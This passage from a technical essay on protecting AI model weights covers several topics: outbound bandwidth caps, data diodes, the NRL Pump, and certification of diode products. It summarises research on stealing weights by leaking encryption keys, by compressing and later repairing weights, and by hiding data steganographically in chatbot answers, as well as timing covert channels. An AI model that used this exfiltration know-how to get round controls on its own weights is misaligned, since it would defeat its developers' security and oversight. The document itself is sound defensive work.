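The same paper sorts thefts by speed. The fastest finish before anybody can react. Others take days or weeks, which gives the developer's staff a chance to notice and intervene. The slowest take months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having. A cap can rule out the fastest thefts, but making a theft take years usually requires further measures. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking a model's answers against a trusted copy could stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day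 to more than 200 days.

Waiting for a model to go out of date is little help, however, if the main worry is misuse.

### The key can leave when the weights can't

Suppose a developer caps an enclave's output at 1 kilobit per second, so that the weights would take 254 years to leak. The developer also moves copies between sites on encrypted drives, as the SL5 draft requires for anything too large for its cap. A thief who copies one of these drives can't read it without the key. But the enclave holds the key, and malware there can send it out in about a quarter of a second without exceeding the cap.

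The 254-year figure applies only if every byte of the weights has to pass through the cap. If the thief already has an encrypted copy, only the decryption key has to leak. S then drops from 8 trillion bits to 256, and no usable cap is slow enough to protect the key. The encrypted copy could come from a drive, a backup or a file in a cloud storage account.

Watching the traffic doesn't solve this either. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a detector against attackers who hide data in a model's choice between almost equally likely words. Some attackers who hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected through all 250 responses in the test. They conclude that leaks at such rates may be too slow to steal a whole model but can still expose small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte takes about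 270 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key takes about 8,500, or roughly 13 pages of text.

Malware on the machine that encrypts the drives may not need the link, because it can encrypt them with a key the thief already knows. A developer should therefore guard an encrypted drive almost as carefully as an unencrypted one. Encryption still protects a stolen drive from a thief who has no access to the enclave, which is probably the more common kind.

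### How small a thief can make the weights

A thief may be able to compress the weights to less than a terabyte before sending them out. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work well without further repair. A thief only needs a file that can be repaired later, and can use a lot of computing to repair it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much further a model can be compressed when it can be repaired afterwards.

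They divided the weights in each layer of a model into small groups and used a clustering algorithm to find a short list of typical groups, called a codebook. The compressed file stores the codebook and, for each group, the number of the closest entry. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, for up to four rounds. To recover the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the file and trained the damaged model for a while on ordinary text.

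Their best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each. They reduced it to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the original. It then scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A version compressed to the same size by a standard method scored 23.5%. A model with random weights and the same retraining scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the retraining alone did not supply the knowledge.

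Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The test score also does not reflect all of the damage. The model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, and nobody tested the model on long tasks, where small mistakes add up.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight. The team retrained it on only 50 million tokens, so a thief who used more might recover more of the lost performance.

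The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. It depends mainly on Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues measured only the numerical error, not whether the compressed model could still answer questions. They did find that larger models tended to compress with less error, which is worrying because the leading models are larger still.

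These ratios all assume that the original file stores each weight in 16 bits. Some models in commercial use already store each weight in 4 bits. If a developer's terabyte file does too, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight makes it only about 3.5 times smaller.

A careful designer should probably treat 10-fold compression as likely and 100-fold as possible. The times for a terabyte then become:

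| Rate | Uncompressed | 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |

At the 50 gigabytes a month in RAND's recommendations, sending out an uncompressed terabyte would take 20 months. Compressing it 10-fold would cut that to two months, and compressing it 100-fold would cut it to six days.

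Brown and colleagues also calculated how much compression shortens the theft when a thief hides the weights in a chatbot's answers. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. At the top of their ranges, the thief runs 200,000 fake accounts, each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the text can carry hidden data. The thief then receives 4.8 billion bits a day and needs 6,000 days to steal the weights, or about 188 days with 32-fold compression.

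If the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft on any day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.999ᵀ, with T in days. Compression raises that chance from about 1 in 400 to 83%. If each account also receives one picture a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. The calculation assumes that taking more data each day doesn't raise the risk of detection, which seems to favor the thief. It also assumes more compression than the tests support, since Qwen2-1.5B had already dropped to 48.4% at about 28-fold compression.

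Developers can't do much to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10%.

### When the answers outweigh the model

A cap has to be at least as large as the legitimate output, so the size of a model must be compared with the amount of text it produces. Ryan Greenblatt made this comparison in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He didn't claim the idea was new, but later papers on caps, including the one by Brown and colleagues, build on his version.

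If a model were going to process vastly more text in use than it was trained on, its developer would have done better to put more computing power into training a stronger model. A leading model is therefore unlikely to process more than 10 or 100 times as much text in its lifetime as it was trained on, and the ratio may well be lower. A well-known rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per weight. Models also take in much more text than they generate, and the input doesn't have to be sent out. Greenblatt concluded that a model might generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights.

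The developer can also compress the answers. A weaker model, which the developer could tolerate losing, runs at both ends of the link and predicts each next word. The link then carries information only where the stronger model's choice is hard to predict.

Greenblatt considered a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, so a thief who used the entire lifetime allowance would get only a tenth of the weights. But a small experiment in the same post compressed text only to just under 1 bit per token, which would make the books almost as large as the weights. Greenblatt put the chance that a cap could cheaply rule out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that it would at least be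 a useful line of defence at about 60%.

Since then, the comparison has moved in the thief's favour, because leading models seem to be far smaller than 100 terabytes and people use them far more. A 2026 post, *text compression can help secure model weights*, puts both the size of a leading model and OpenAI's daily text output at roughly one terabyte, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. These are rough guesses. A comment under the post suggests 1 to 10 terabytes for the model and the same range for each data centre's daily output, citing Elon Musk's statement that Grok-4 has 3 trillion weights.

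The time needed to steal a model's weights depends heavily on how many users the system serves. At 4 bytes per token, a research group that needs 10,000 tokens per second needs an allowance of 40 kilobytes per second, enough to carry out a terabyte of weights in about 289 days. A public service that needs a million tokens per second needs 4 megabytes per second, enough to carry out the same terabyte in 2.9 days. If a thief first compresses the weights 10-fold, these times fall to 29 days and 7 hours. With 100-fold compression, they fall to 2.9 days and 42 minutes.

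These are the shortest possible times, because a thief who used the whole allowance would block the real answers. A research group might not notice a slow service over a weekend, but a public service that stopped answering for seven hours would quickly alert the company. The company would still need to be able to cut the connection within those seven hours.

Compressing the answers would make the weights slower to steal. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used small models adapted to particular topics to compress chatbot conversations losslessly. Their results work out at roughly 1.4 bits per token, compared with 32 bits for plain text. The public service could then lower its cap by a factor of more than 20, and an uncompressed terabyte would take about two months to leave. A thief who had compressed the weights 14-fold, as in the test on Qwen2-1.5B,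 would need a little under five days, so the two kinds of compression largely cancel out.

The paper also tests a much tighter link. A weak model outside the cap drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model sends back only the replies, which take ten bits. On the harder tests, this method fixed between 7% and 38% of the problems that the weak model had got wrong and the strong one could solve. It fixed more on the easier tests, but the weak model did almost as well there when it answered its own questions, which means much of the gain came from reconsidering its answer. The method isn't reliable enough for a public service yet, though a research group might accept it for its most dangerous model.

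Whatever the cap, the stolen total keeps growing while the thief stays undetected. Redwood Research suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo one such rearrangement for a single layer of a small model, but that recovering the whole model this way was much harder. Rearranging the weights might slow a thief down, but a developer shouldn't count the 289 days from zero again after each rearrangement.

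### Research methods fit in a message

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the knowledge of how to build a model, unlike the weights, has no natural "size defense". They also found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

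A 500-word description of a method is about 24,000 bits, which takes 24 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second. Some methods are much larger, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. At the same rate, 50,000 lines of 40 characters each, or 2 megabytes, would take about four and a half hours to send, while the weights would take 254 years.

Stolen weights give a thief one model to use straight away, but a stolen method can be worth more because it may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing for the same result. But a thief without the computers, data and engineers to train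 a large model can't use a stolen method directly, and some methods stay secret or useful for only a few weeks.

For the most sensitive methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest security level calls for environments with no outside network connection. Allowing an inward link would relax that requirement a little, and allowing capped outward traffic would relax it much more. If the model does research, a new method may leave the enclave in a legitimate answer, so the network that receives the answers also needs the stricter protection.

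A thief may also leave the weights where they are and secretly give the model work to do. The answers can be short even if the task is dangerous, so they fit easily under a cap on outgoing data. Greenblatt considered this much less serious than losing the weights but still potentially a huge problem. The developer can, however, end it by regaining control of the machines.

### Why integrity has no safe rate

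Slowing down incoming data doesn't protect integrity the way slowing down outgoing data can protect weights. Half of a model's weights may be of little use to a thief, so the theft has to continue for a long time. But a command to delete the weights may be only a few dozen bytes long and does all its damage on arrival, so the outcome depends on whether the system accepts it.

The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues show the same thing. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents take up about a megabyte, which could enter in a little over two hours at 1 kilobit per second. At that rate, the 60-terabyte training set from the earlier examples would take about 15,000 years. A limit low enough to delay the poisoned documents by even a day would make training impossible, so the developer has to rely on checking what comes in, and the checks have to work nearly every time.

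Replacing an inward one-way link with an outbound cap also removes an obstacle to some attacks on integrity. Malware like that used in the SolarWinds attack has to report to its operators that it has arrived and what it has found. This takes only a few hundred bytes, so any cap that lets a useful answer out will let the report out too.

### What a cap can protect

A cap is mainly suited to protecting weights, and only if the legitimate output is small. For the research group with 10,000 tokens per second, the cap gives staff between three days and several weeks to catch a thief, depending on how well the weights compress. That seems a reasonable defence if somebody is watching every day, including holidays. For a public service with a million tokens per second, the cap might give staff less than an hour. Such a service also needs to check its answers for hidden data, and the cap keeps a thief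 who evades the checks from taking everything at once.

Keys, research methods, passwords and usernames are too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect. If they must stay secret even after an attacker takes over the machines that hold them, those machines need a strict inward link or no connection at all. This is hard to arrange for keys, because a machine that runs an encrypted model has to decrypt it first. One workaround is to keep long-lived backups and their keys in the archive behind an inward link, and to deliver the weights to the serving enclave on a drive kept under constant guard, which staff destroy after loading the weights. A thief in the serving enclave might still send out the key, but would have no encrypted copy to use it on.

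## What the link's purpose changes in its design

A developer who needs a strict inward link can't just buy an industrial gateway and turn it round, because the diode is only one part of the design and the link's purpose affects most of the other parts. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises against relying on a single appliance between two networks to remove the risk.

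### The same parts in different places

| Part of the design | Inward link | Outward link |
|---|---|---|
| End inside the protected network | Receiver | Sender |
| Hardware to leave out at that end | Anything that can transmit to the outside | Anything that can receive from the outside |
| Computers an attacker may control without breaking the main guarantee | All of them, on both sides | All of those outside |
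| What a content filter looks for | Malware, malformed files, poisoned data | Secrets |
| Where the final check belongs | Inside, after the diode | Inside, before the diode |
| Where staff can compare logs from both ends | Inside | Outside, if the logs aren't secret |

Diode makers often remove the transmitter from one side and the matching receiver from the other, according to Chan and Zhou. Either removal blocks reverse traffic, but the owner of the protected network should rely on the removal at its own end, since an attacker may be able to tamper with the other. The sender in the home-made diode described earlier has a working receive port, which detects the light that loops back. If that diode points outward, an inspector has to check that no other fibre feeds the port.

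The receiving computer on an inward link sits in the protected network, unlike a plant's, and has to process whatever an attacker sends. An enclave therefore has more reason than a plant to want a small receiving program that people can audit. Story and den Besten counted the lines of code in three open-source programs for diodes. Their own, pydiode, has 1,887, and UDPcast has 7,709. A third, lidi, has only 3,592 but depends on libraries with another 887,355. (The figure for pydiode leaves out the Python language it runs on, which is much larger.)

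The position of the content filter matters for the same reason. An attacker who controls the outside network can bypass an inward link's only filter if it is outside, but putting the only filter inside means that complicated software has to open hostile files within the protected network. It is safer to have a computer outside convert each file to a simple format and a much simpler program inside check that the result follows the format exactly. An attacker who takes over the converter still has to produce a file that passes the check. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a supplier's brochure, adds that virus scanners need regular updates, which are awkward to deliver to an isolated network.

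An outward filter has to check data before they reach the diode, because nobody can recall them once they have crossed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence agency, tells government bodies to check the protective markings on data they manually export. For secret and top-secret systems, it also suggests validating digital signatures and searching the text for keywords. Data that fail a check are quarantined until somebody reviews them. These checks are good at catching mistakes, but malware could encrypt part of the weights to hide any suspicious words. A filter that accepts only a few short, fixed formats leaves a thief less room to hide data. It should run on its own machine directly in front of the diode, so that an intruder elsewhere in the protected network can't send data around it.

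Whichever way a link points, a laptop that an administrator uses at both ends can carry data the wrong way, as a memory stick can. Equipment used to maintain the inner end of an inward link should therefore stay inside, and the people who use it need clearance for the secrets there, though those who run the outer end don't. Staff at the inner end of an outward link need to be trusted with the plant's machinery, and office staff can look after the rest. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the NCSC and partner agencies from six other countries suggest that the most critical security equipment may need an administrator who is physically present.

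Logs can travel over the link in the same direction as the data. The Australian Signals Directorate lists central monitoring, in which one system collects logs from networks of different classifications, as a typical use of cross-domain equipment. If the link points inward, that system has to be inside the protected network, so the people who run the sending end see only what happens on their own side. Nexor's *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance* promotes the opposite flow, in which a device inspects security logs from a classified network and releases them to a less trusted one. In a weight enclave, that flow would give data another way out and would need its own justification.

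### Sending without an acknowledgement

Because a diode blocks acknowledgements from the receiver, the sender has to estimate how fast the receiver can work and protect the data against losses it cannot detect.

The simplest measure is pacing, which means sending more slowly than the link allows. The sender can also send everything twice. If each packet has a one in 10,000 chance of being lost, and losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is one in 100 million. In practice, losses tend to come in bursts, so the two copies need to be sent some time apart.

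Error-correcting codes need less extra data than sending every packet twice. The sender takes a group of k data packets and calculates r repair packets from them. With the kind of code that UDPcast uses, the receiver can rebuild the group from any k of the k + r packets. With 128 data packets and 32 repair packets, it can lose any 32 and still recover all the data. The repair packets add 25% more traffic, while sending each packet twice adds 100%.

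### What Story and den Besten measured

Story and den Besten tested these measures on their $70 diode. They connected two small Linux computers to it, sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data at a time, and compared checksums of the data sent and received. They typically repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. They also ran some tests on a pair of Mac minis.

The diode itself lost almost no packets. In the Linux tests with a minimal purpose-built program, 99.99% of the lost packets had reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because its program was too slow to collect them. Linux holds incoming packets in a buffer with a default size of about 213 kilobytes, which fills in less than two milliseconds at one gigabit per second. If the program stops reading for longer than that, perhaps to write data to its output, Linux discards new packets.

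netcat, a common tool for sending data between computers, completed only 93.89% of its transfers. It does all its work in one thread, so it can't read packets while it is writing. The other programs could reach 100%, though lidi's default setting didn't:

| Program and setting | Protection against loss | Successful transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| lidi, default | 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
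| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast at 750 megabits per second | 25% repair data | 100% | 3.98 s |
| pydiode, no speed limit | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

The minimal program also worked without repair data or repetition, completing every transfer when it used large packets, kept to 500 megabits per second and wrote the output in a separate thread.

Sending more slowly didn't always help. When the minimal program read and wrote in a single thread, it completed 99.61% of transfers with no speed limit but only 32.62% at 500 megabits per second. Story and den Besten therefore recommend finding out how a particular computer behaves before adding error correction, which can slow the receiver and cause more losses.

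Losses also came in clusters. pydiode sends 100 packets, repeats them, and then moves on to the next 100, so it can survive a run of up to 100 lost packets. In the worst of the rare losses that a full buffer didn't explain, the minimal program lost 109 packets close together, which might have been slightly too many for pydiode to recover.

Ten thousand trials without a failure are still weak evidence that a very large transfer will succeed, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.03%. The 60-terabyte training set from the earlier examples would need 480,000 transfers of this size, so as many as 144 could fail. netcat would fail on about 29,000 of them. At lidi's fastest reliable setting, the set would take about nine days to cross this inexpensive link.

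### What an acknowledgement would carry

Adding a return path just for acknowledgements would solve the reliability problem, but the danger depends on which way the link points.

On an inward link, acknowledgements carry information out. Limiting each one to a bare confirmation that the last message arrived doesn't fully prevent leaks, because malware inside can still encode data in the timing of the acknowledgements, and an accomplice outside can decode it from the delays.

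On an outward link, an acknowledgement carries input into the protected network. Its contents matter most, because a malformed reply might exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. Designers could reduce the reply to a single pulse of light, which leaves almost no room for an exploit. An attacker could still use the timing of the pulses to signal to a program planted earlier, so even this design breaks strict Biba. The attacker could also withhold acknowledgements until the sender's storage filled up and the sender stopped working. The NCSC and its partners ask plant operators to consider whether a failure in a business system could shut down an industrial process. If an outward link accepts acknowledgements, the plant has to be able to run without them.

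### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a device called the Pump to provide acknowledgements on inward links while limiting what they leak. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, describe the basic design, which has a buffer between the two networks:

1. A computer outside sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump stores the message in its buffer and, after a delay, acknowledges it.
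3. The Pump forwards the message to a computer in the protected network.
4. That computer acknowledges the message to the Pump, which deletes its copy.

The inner computer's acknowledgement never reaches the outside, but the buffer alone doesn't stop malware inside from controlling when the outside computer gets its acknowledgement. The malware can stop accepting messages until the buffer is full. The Pump then can't store or acknowledge the next message until the malware takes one out.

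Suppose the shortest possible wait is T. The malware can signal a 0 by waiting T and a 1 by waiting 2T. If N(t) is the number of different messages it can send in time t, then

N(t) = N(t − T) + N(t − 2T),

because every message starts with either a 0, which uses up T, or a 1, which uses up 2T. This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The leak is therefore log₂(1.618)/T, or about 0.69/T bits per second. Using more than two lengths of delay can raise it, but never above 1/T. If T is one millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second, which is plenty for stealing an encryption key.

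The Pump reduces the leak by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement. It keeps a moving average of how long the inner computer takes to accept a message, and chooses the delays so that the outside computer waits about as long on average. Much faster acknowledgements would let the buffer fill and the malware start signalling, while much slower ones would make both computers waste time waiting. The random delays have no fixed maximum, because malware could otherwise wait longer than the maximum and send a signal that the randomness couldn't hide.

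Malware that slows down to fill the buffer also raises the average, which slows down every acknowledgement that follows. Kang and Moskowitz calculate that the leak then falls to at most

1/(n × T),

where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold, provided the moving average covers at least that many. For attacks that signal by changing the average itself, they argue for this limit informally and don't prove it.

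In the earlier example, a buffer of 100 messages would cut the leak from 1,000 bits per second to 10. Sending the 60-terabyte training set at one gigabit per second would take about five and a half days, during which malware could leak up to 600 kilobytes. That is a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights but enough to hold more than 18,000 encryption keys. Moskowitz and Kang themselves argue in *Covert Channels* that a leak's capacity does not sufficiently measure its danger.

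Honest users lose very little speed, since the Pump only matches the pace of the slower inner computer. An operator can reduce the leak further by giving up some speed. Kang and Moskowitz suggest doubling the average delay when the buffer is 80% full and tripling it at 90%. This makes the signals even slower and noisier, but it also slows transfers when an honest computer has fallen behind.

*Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a later version of the Pump that works with whole networks. Only registered programs can use it, and its administrator must have clearance for the protected network. The programs that adapt the Pump to databases and other applications run outside it, so a flaw in one of them doesn't weaken confidentiality.

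The 1997 design has another small leak, because the Pump notifies the outside computer when a connection fails. Malware inside can break connections to send signals. Kang and colleagues limit this leak by enforcing a minimum time before a connection can restart and by recording connections that fail often.

*Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, a set of conference slides, calls the Pump "very hard to analyze". A diode is much easier to understand, and its guarantee doesn't depend on software or statistics. The Pump is closer to a very tight outbound cap. It suits an operator who can tolerate a small leak in return for reliable delivery, and the operator of a network that holds weights but no keys might be able to. It would be a poor choice for the archive of backups and keys described in the previous section.

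### When data go missing

Losing data has different consequences in each direction. If an outward link drops a temperature reading, another will usually follow within seconds. A longer failure is dangerous because it leaves people outside looking at old numbers. Operators in the plant's control room still have their instruments, but staff at a remote centre watching an unstaffed site might not know what is happening there. The NCSC guidance includes questions about what would happen if a link failed and whether operators have tested a way of working manually. Each reading should carry a time and a serial number so the display can show when the data are out of date.

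For an outward link that carries security logs, a gap in the records may also be a sign of an attack, because an intruder could flood the link with junk until the receiver started dropping records. Monitoring staff should therefore treat missing records as an alarm, even though most gaps will have innocent causes.

On an inward link, nobody outside can see when the receiver has failed. Story and den Besten found that lidi's receiving program never exited after a failed transfer, so they stopped it after 60 seconds. UDPcast's receiver once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. When Story and den Besten sent much longer streams between Mac minis, the computers crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. In each case, a sender on a real inward link could have kept transmitting to a receiver that was no longer working.

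Missing data may also go unnoticed inside the enclave, because a model can train on a data set with a few files missing without triggering an error message. A checksum at the end of each transfer catches damaged data, but not a transfer that never arrived. The sender should therefore number its transfers and include a list of everything it has sent, so that a computer inside can look for gaps.

If staff inside ask colleagues outside to resend particular missing files, the requests become a reverse channel. Malware on the receiving computer could falsely report that certain transfers had failed. Each choice from 480,000 transfers can convey about 19 bits, so 14 requests would be enough to reveal a 256-bit key to anyone outside who saw them.

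The sender can avoid this by repeating the whole training set on a fixed schedule. If 0.03% of transfers fail and the failures are independent, an average of 0.04 transfers out of 480,000 will fail in both of two passes. The second pass doubles the transfer time, and it won't help if the receiver is down during both. Because a partial program update can be worse than none, the enclave should install an update only when every file has arrived and the signatures are valid.

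### Parts list for a weight enclave

A strict inward link feeding a weight enclave would need the following parts, in roughly the order in which the data meet them:

1. Conversion computers outside, in a staging area like the one in the SL5 draft. They turn incoming files into a few simple formats, so that the most complicated and vulnerable software stays out of the enclave.
2. A sending computer that paces the data, adds error correction and repeats everything on a fixed schedule. It can't respond to losses, so it has to prepare for them in advance. It should hold no secrets, because the design assumes that an attacker may control it.
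3. A diode whose enclave end has no working transmitter. The developer can then inspect the part that keeps the weights in without relying on equipment outside.
4. A receiving computer with a large buffer and a short, simple program that reads packets in its own thread. This prevents most losses and gives an attacker less code to exploit. A separate timer should restart the program if it hangs, since nobody outside will notice.
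5. A checking computer between the receiver and the rest of the enclave. It verifies formats, checksums and signatures, and quarantines anything that fails, because an attacker may have taken over the conversion computers or the receiver.
6. A gap detector inside, which compares what has arrived with the sender's numbered list. It should also expect a short signal every minute or so, to distinguish a broken link from a quiet one.
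7. A meter that records how much data crosses. The GCSB recommends watching the volume through a diode because a sudden change can indicate an attack. Some senders, including pydiode, add padding to keep their speed constant, so the meter should count the useful data and ignore the padding.
8. A maintenance console and spare parts that remain in the enclave. Staff should destroy any storage they replace, because a discarded drive could carry out what the diode keeps in.
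9. A log store inside, with copies of the sender's logs arriving over the link. Investigators can then compare both ends without letting the enclave's records out.
10. No return path for acknowledgements, not even through a Pump, if the enclave holds keys or other short secrets. An enclave that already has a capped outward path for answers could use it to report missing files, but those reports should count towards the cap.

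## What has to be shown before the link is trusted

A developer who has assembled these parts still needs good reasons to believe that the weights can't get out through them. The operator of a power station with an outward link instead needs reasons to believe that nobody outside can affect the machinery.

### One equation, two purposes

Let V(s, r) stand for everything that happens on the sending side of a diode when the people and programs there do s and those on the receiving side do r. A perfect diode satisfies

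V(s, r₁) = V(s, r₂)

for every s, r₁ and r₂. In words, nothing that the receiving side does makes any difference to the sending side. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

With an inward link, the weight enclave is on the receiving side, and V is everything a thief outside could observe. V stays the same whatever the enclave's machines do. With an outward link, the power station is on the sending side, and V is the station's behaviour, which outsiders can't change.

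No real device satisfies the equation exactly, because a sensitive enough instrument will detect some faint electrical trace of one side on the other. If the link protects a secret, an evaluator has to assume that a hostile program in the enclave produces the trace deliberately and that an accomplice outside knows what to look for. The program can repeat a faint signal until the accomplice can distinguish it from the noise. Such traces usually matter less when the link protects a system, since a pump controller doesn't respond to a tiny change in background noise. The evaluator can then ignore them unless somebody has already planted a program to detect them.

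Both claims depend on nobody tampering with the diode or adding another cable, but the operator of an outward link also has to assume that the plant's computers started out clean and that its staff don't bring in malware.

### What the makers of three diodes claim

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document that lists the threats the product counters, the assumptions it depends on and the parts evaluators will examine. Evaluators check the product against this document, so a product can pass and still be unsuitable for a purpose its maker didn't have in mind.

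*Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes a gateway that combines a diode with software. *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, 2025) covers a small module that plugs into the receiving computer. *Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2025) describes a metal box, formerly called the Fort Fox diode, made by the Dutch company Sentyron.

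| | OPSWAT gateway | Arbit module | Sentyron box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Data leaking from the receiving side; attacks by either side on the other; the receiving side learning the sending network's addresses | Data leaking from the receiving side | Data passing back from the receiving side, which would expose its secrets or let it tamper with the sending side |
| Assumptions | Honest staff, secure premises and no other connection | A trained installer, protection from physical interference and power within stated limits | Premises that meet the stricter side's rules, no connection except units pointing the same way, and power that the receiving side can't control |
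| Evaluated parts | The modified optical transceivers and the programs that send and receive through them | The module, which has no software | The box, which has no software or memory |
| Left out | Protocol connectors, configuration tools, fibre cards, the cable and guaranteed delivery | The computers at both ends, their software and guaranteed delivery | The computers and networks at both ends |

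All three makers mention both industrial and secret networks as uses, but they emphasise different ones. Fernández Otero calls the sending network trusted and the receiving network untrusted, as in a power station that sends readings to its office, and treats a classified network that receives data as only a second use. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems names a leak from the receiving side as the only threat it considers, and assumes highly capable attackers on both sides. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh claim confidentiality for the receiving side and integrity for the sending side, and say that customers usually need only one of the two.

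### What changes when the link points the other way

Evidence that no signal passes from the receiving side to the sending side remains valid whichever way the link points. It supports using the link for either confidentiality or integrity, which is why Sentyron can make both claims about one box. But a developer can't reuse the conclusion that the protected network is safe, because turning the link round puts different equipment inside that network.

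The evaluation left out the software that unpacks data from the OPSWAT gateway and passes it on. In a power station, this software is on the office side, and the station's safety doesn't depend on it. If a developer reverses the gateway to feed a weight enclave, the same software runs inside the enclave and handles whatever an attacker sends. The diode still keeps the weights in, but a flaw in the software could give the attacker control of a machine in the enclave.

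The gateway also removes network addresses from the data, so someone in the office can't use them to map the plant's network. With an inward link, this would hide the outside network from the enclave, which has little use.

The evaluation considers attacks on the receiving side, but Fernández Otero argues only that a one-way flow "mitigates the majority of attacks", since most need feedback from the target. That may be enough for an office network with other defences. In an enclave, the remaining attacks are the main danger to integrity, and they include poisoned training data, which needs no feedback.

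OPSWAT (2024) nevertheless presented its certificate as supporting both industrial and government uses. The certificate apparently covers the same product under a new name. That claim is reasonable for the one-way hardware, but a government buyer would have to assess the rest of the gateway separately.

A power station that chose the Arbit module because of its certificate would have the reverse problem. It would have strong evidence that nothing can come back through the module but none that its readings will arrive, which matters if staff at a remote centre rely on them.

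### How much assurance is enough

Common Criteria grades evaluations from Evaluation Assurance Level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. The level reflects how thoroughly evaluators checked the maker's claim, whatever the claim was. The OPSWAT gateway has EAL4 with additions, and the other two have EAL7 with additions. All three evaluations include the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis, so they differ mainly in the evidence about design and development. At EAL7, for example, the maker has to provide a formal mathematical model of the security policy.

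A simple device can reach EAL7 more easily than a complicated one. Sentyron's box is essentially two transceivers with one connection between them, so there is little to model. The evaluation doesn't cover the computers on either side, which may run millions of lines of code that nobody has evaluated.

A common complaint about Common Criteria, that "the paperwork, not the product, is the test subject", seems too harsh for these two diodes. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues repeat it in *vCDS*, a paper from the US Air Force and two universities. But Ton (2023) says in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* that evaluators spent ten days testing whether a signal from the receiving side could reach the box's other connections. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), reports that the Arbit module withstood penetration tests that assumed highly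 capable attackers.

But the full evaluation reports are confidential in both cases, so outsiders can't see how strong any remaining signal was. A developer with a lot to lose should ask for the figures or repeat the measurements.

Daughety and colleagues trust mathematical proof more and write that proven trustworthiness "cannot be broken". That holds only for what the proof covers. A diode could be proven secure in a model that leaves out its power supply and still leak through that supply in practice.

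Governments often set a minimum level of assurance. In New Zealand, the GCSB requires a diode rated at least EAL2, or one that meets a standard set of requirements for such products, between a RESTRICTED network and an UNCLASSIFIED one. If the higher network is CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, it requires a "high assurance" diode. The requirement depends on the classification of the higher network, not on the gap between the two, so a TOP SECRET network needs the same kind of diode whether it connects to an UNCLASSIFIED network or a SECRET one.

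A link to a foreign network has an extra requirement in one case. If it comes from a network carrying information that only New Zealanders may see, it also needs a diode of at least EAL4.

By this standard, a developer who considers model weights as sensitive as a SECRET document would want a high-assurance diode even for a link to the company's own internal network. The GCSB's scale is much less useful for integrity, because a power station with no secrets would rank at the bottom even though a false command there could kill someone. For an outward link, the required assurance should depend on the damage that outside interference could do.

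### Signals that could travel backwards

An evaluator has to consider every physical means by which the receiving side could affect the sending side.

The most obvious way for data to travel back is as light along the fibre. The Arbit module prevents this because the port facing the sender has a light detector and nothing that can emit light. An evaluator can examine the parts and check with an instrument that the port sends no light into the fibre, whatever the receiving computer does.

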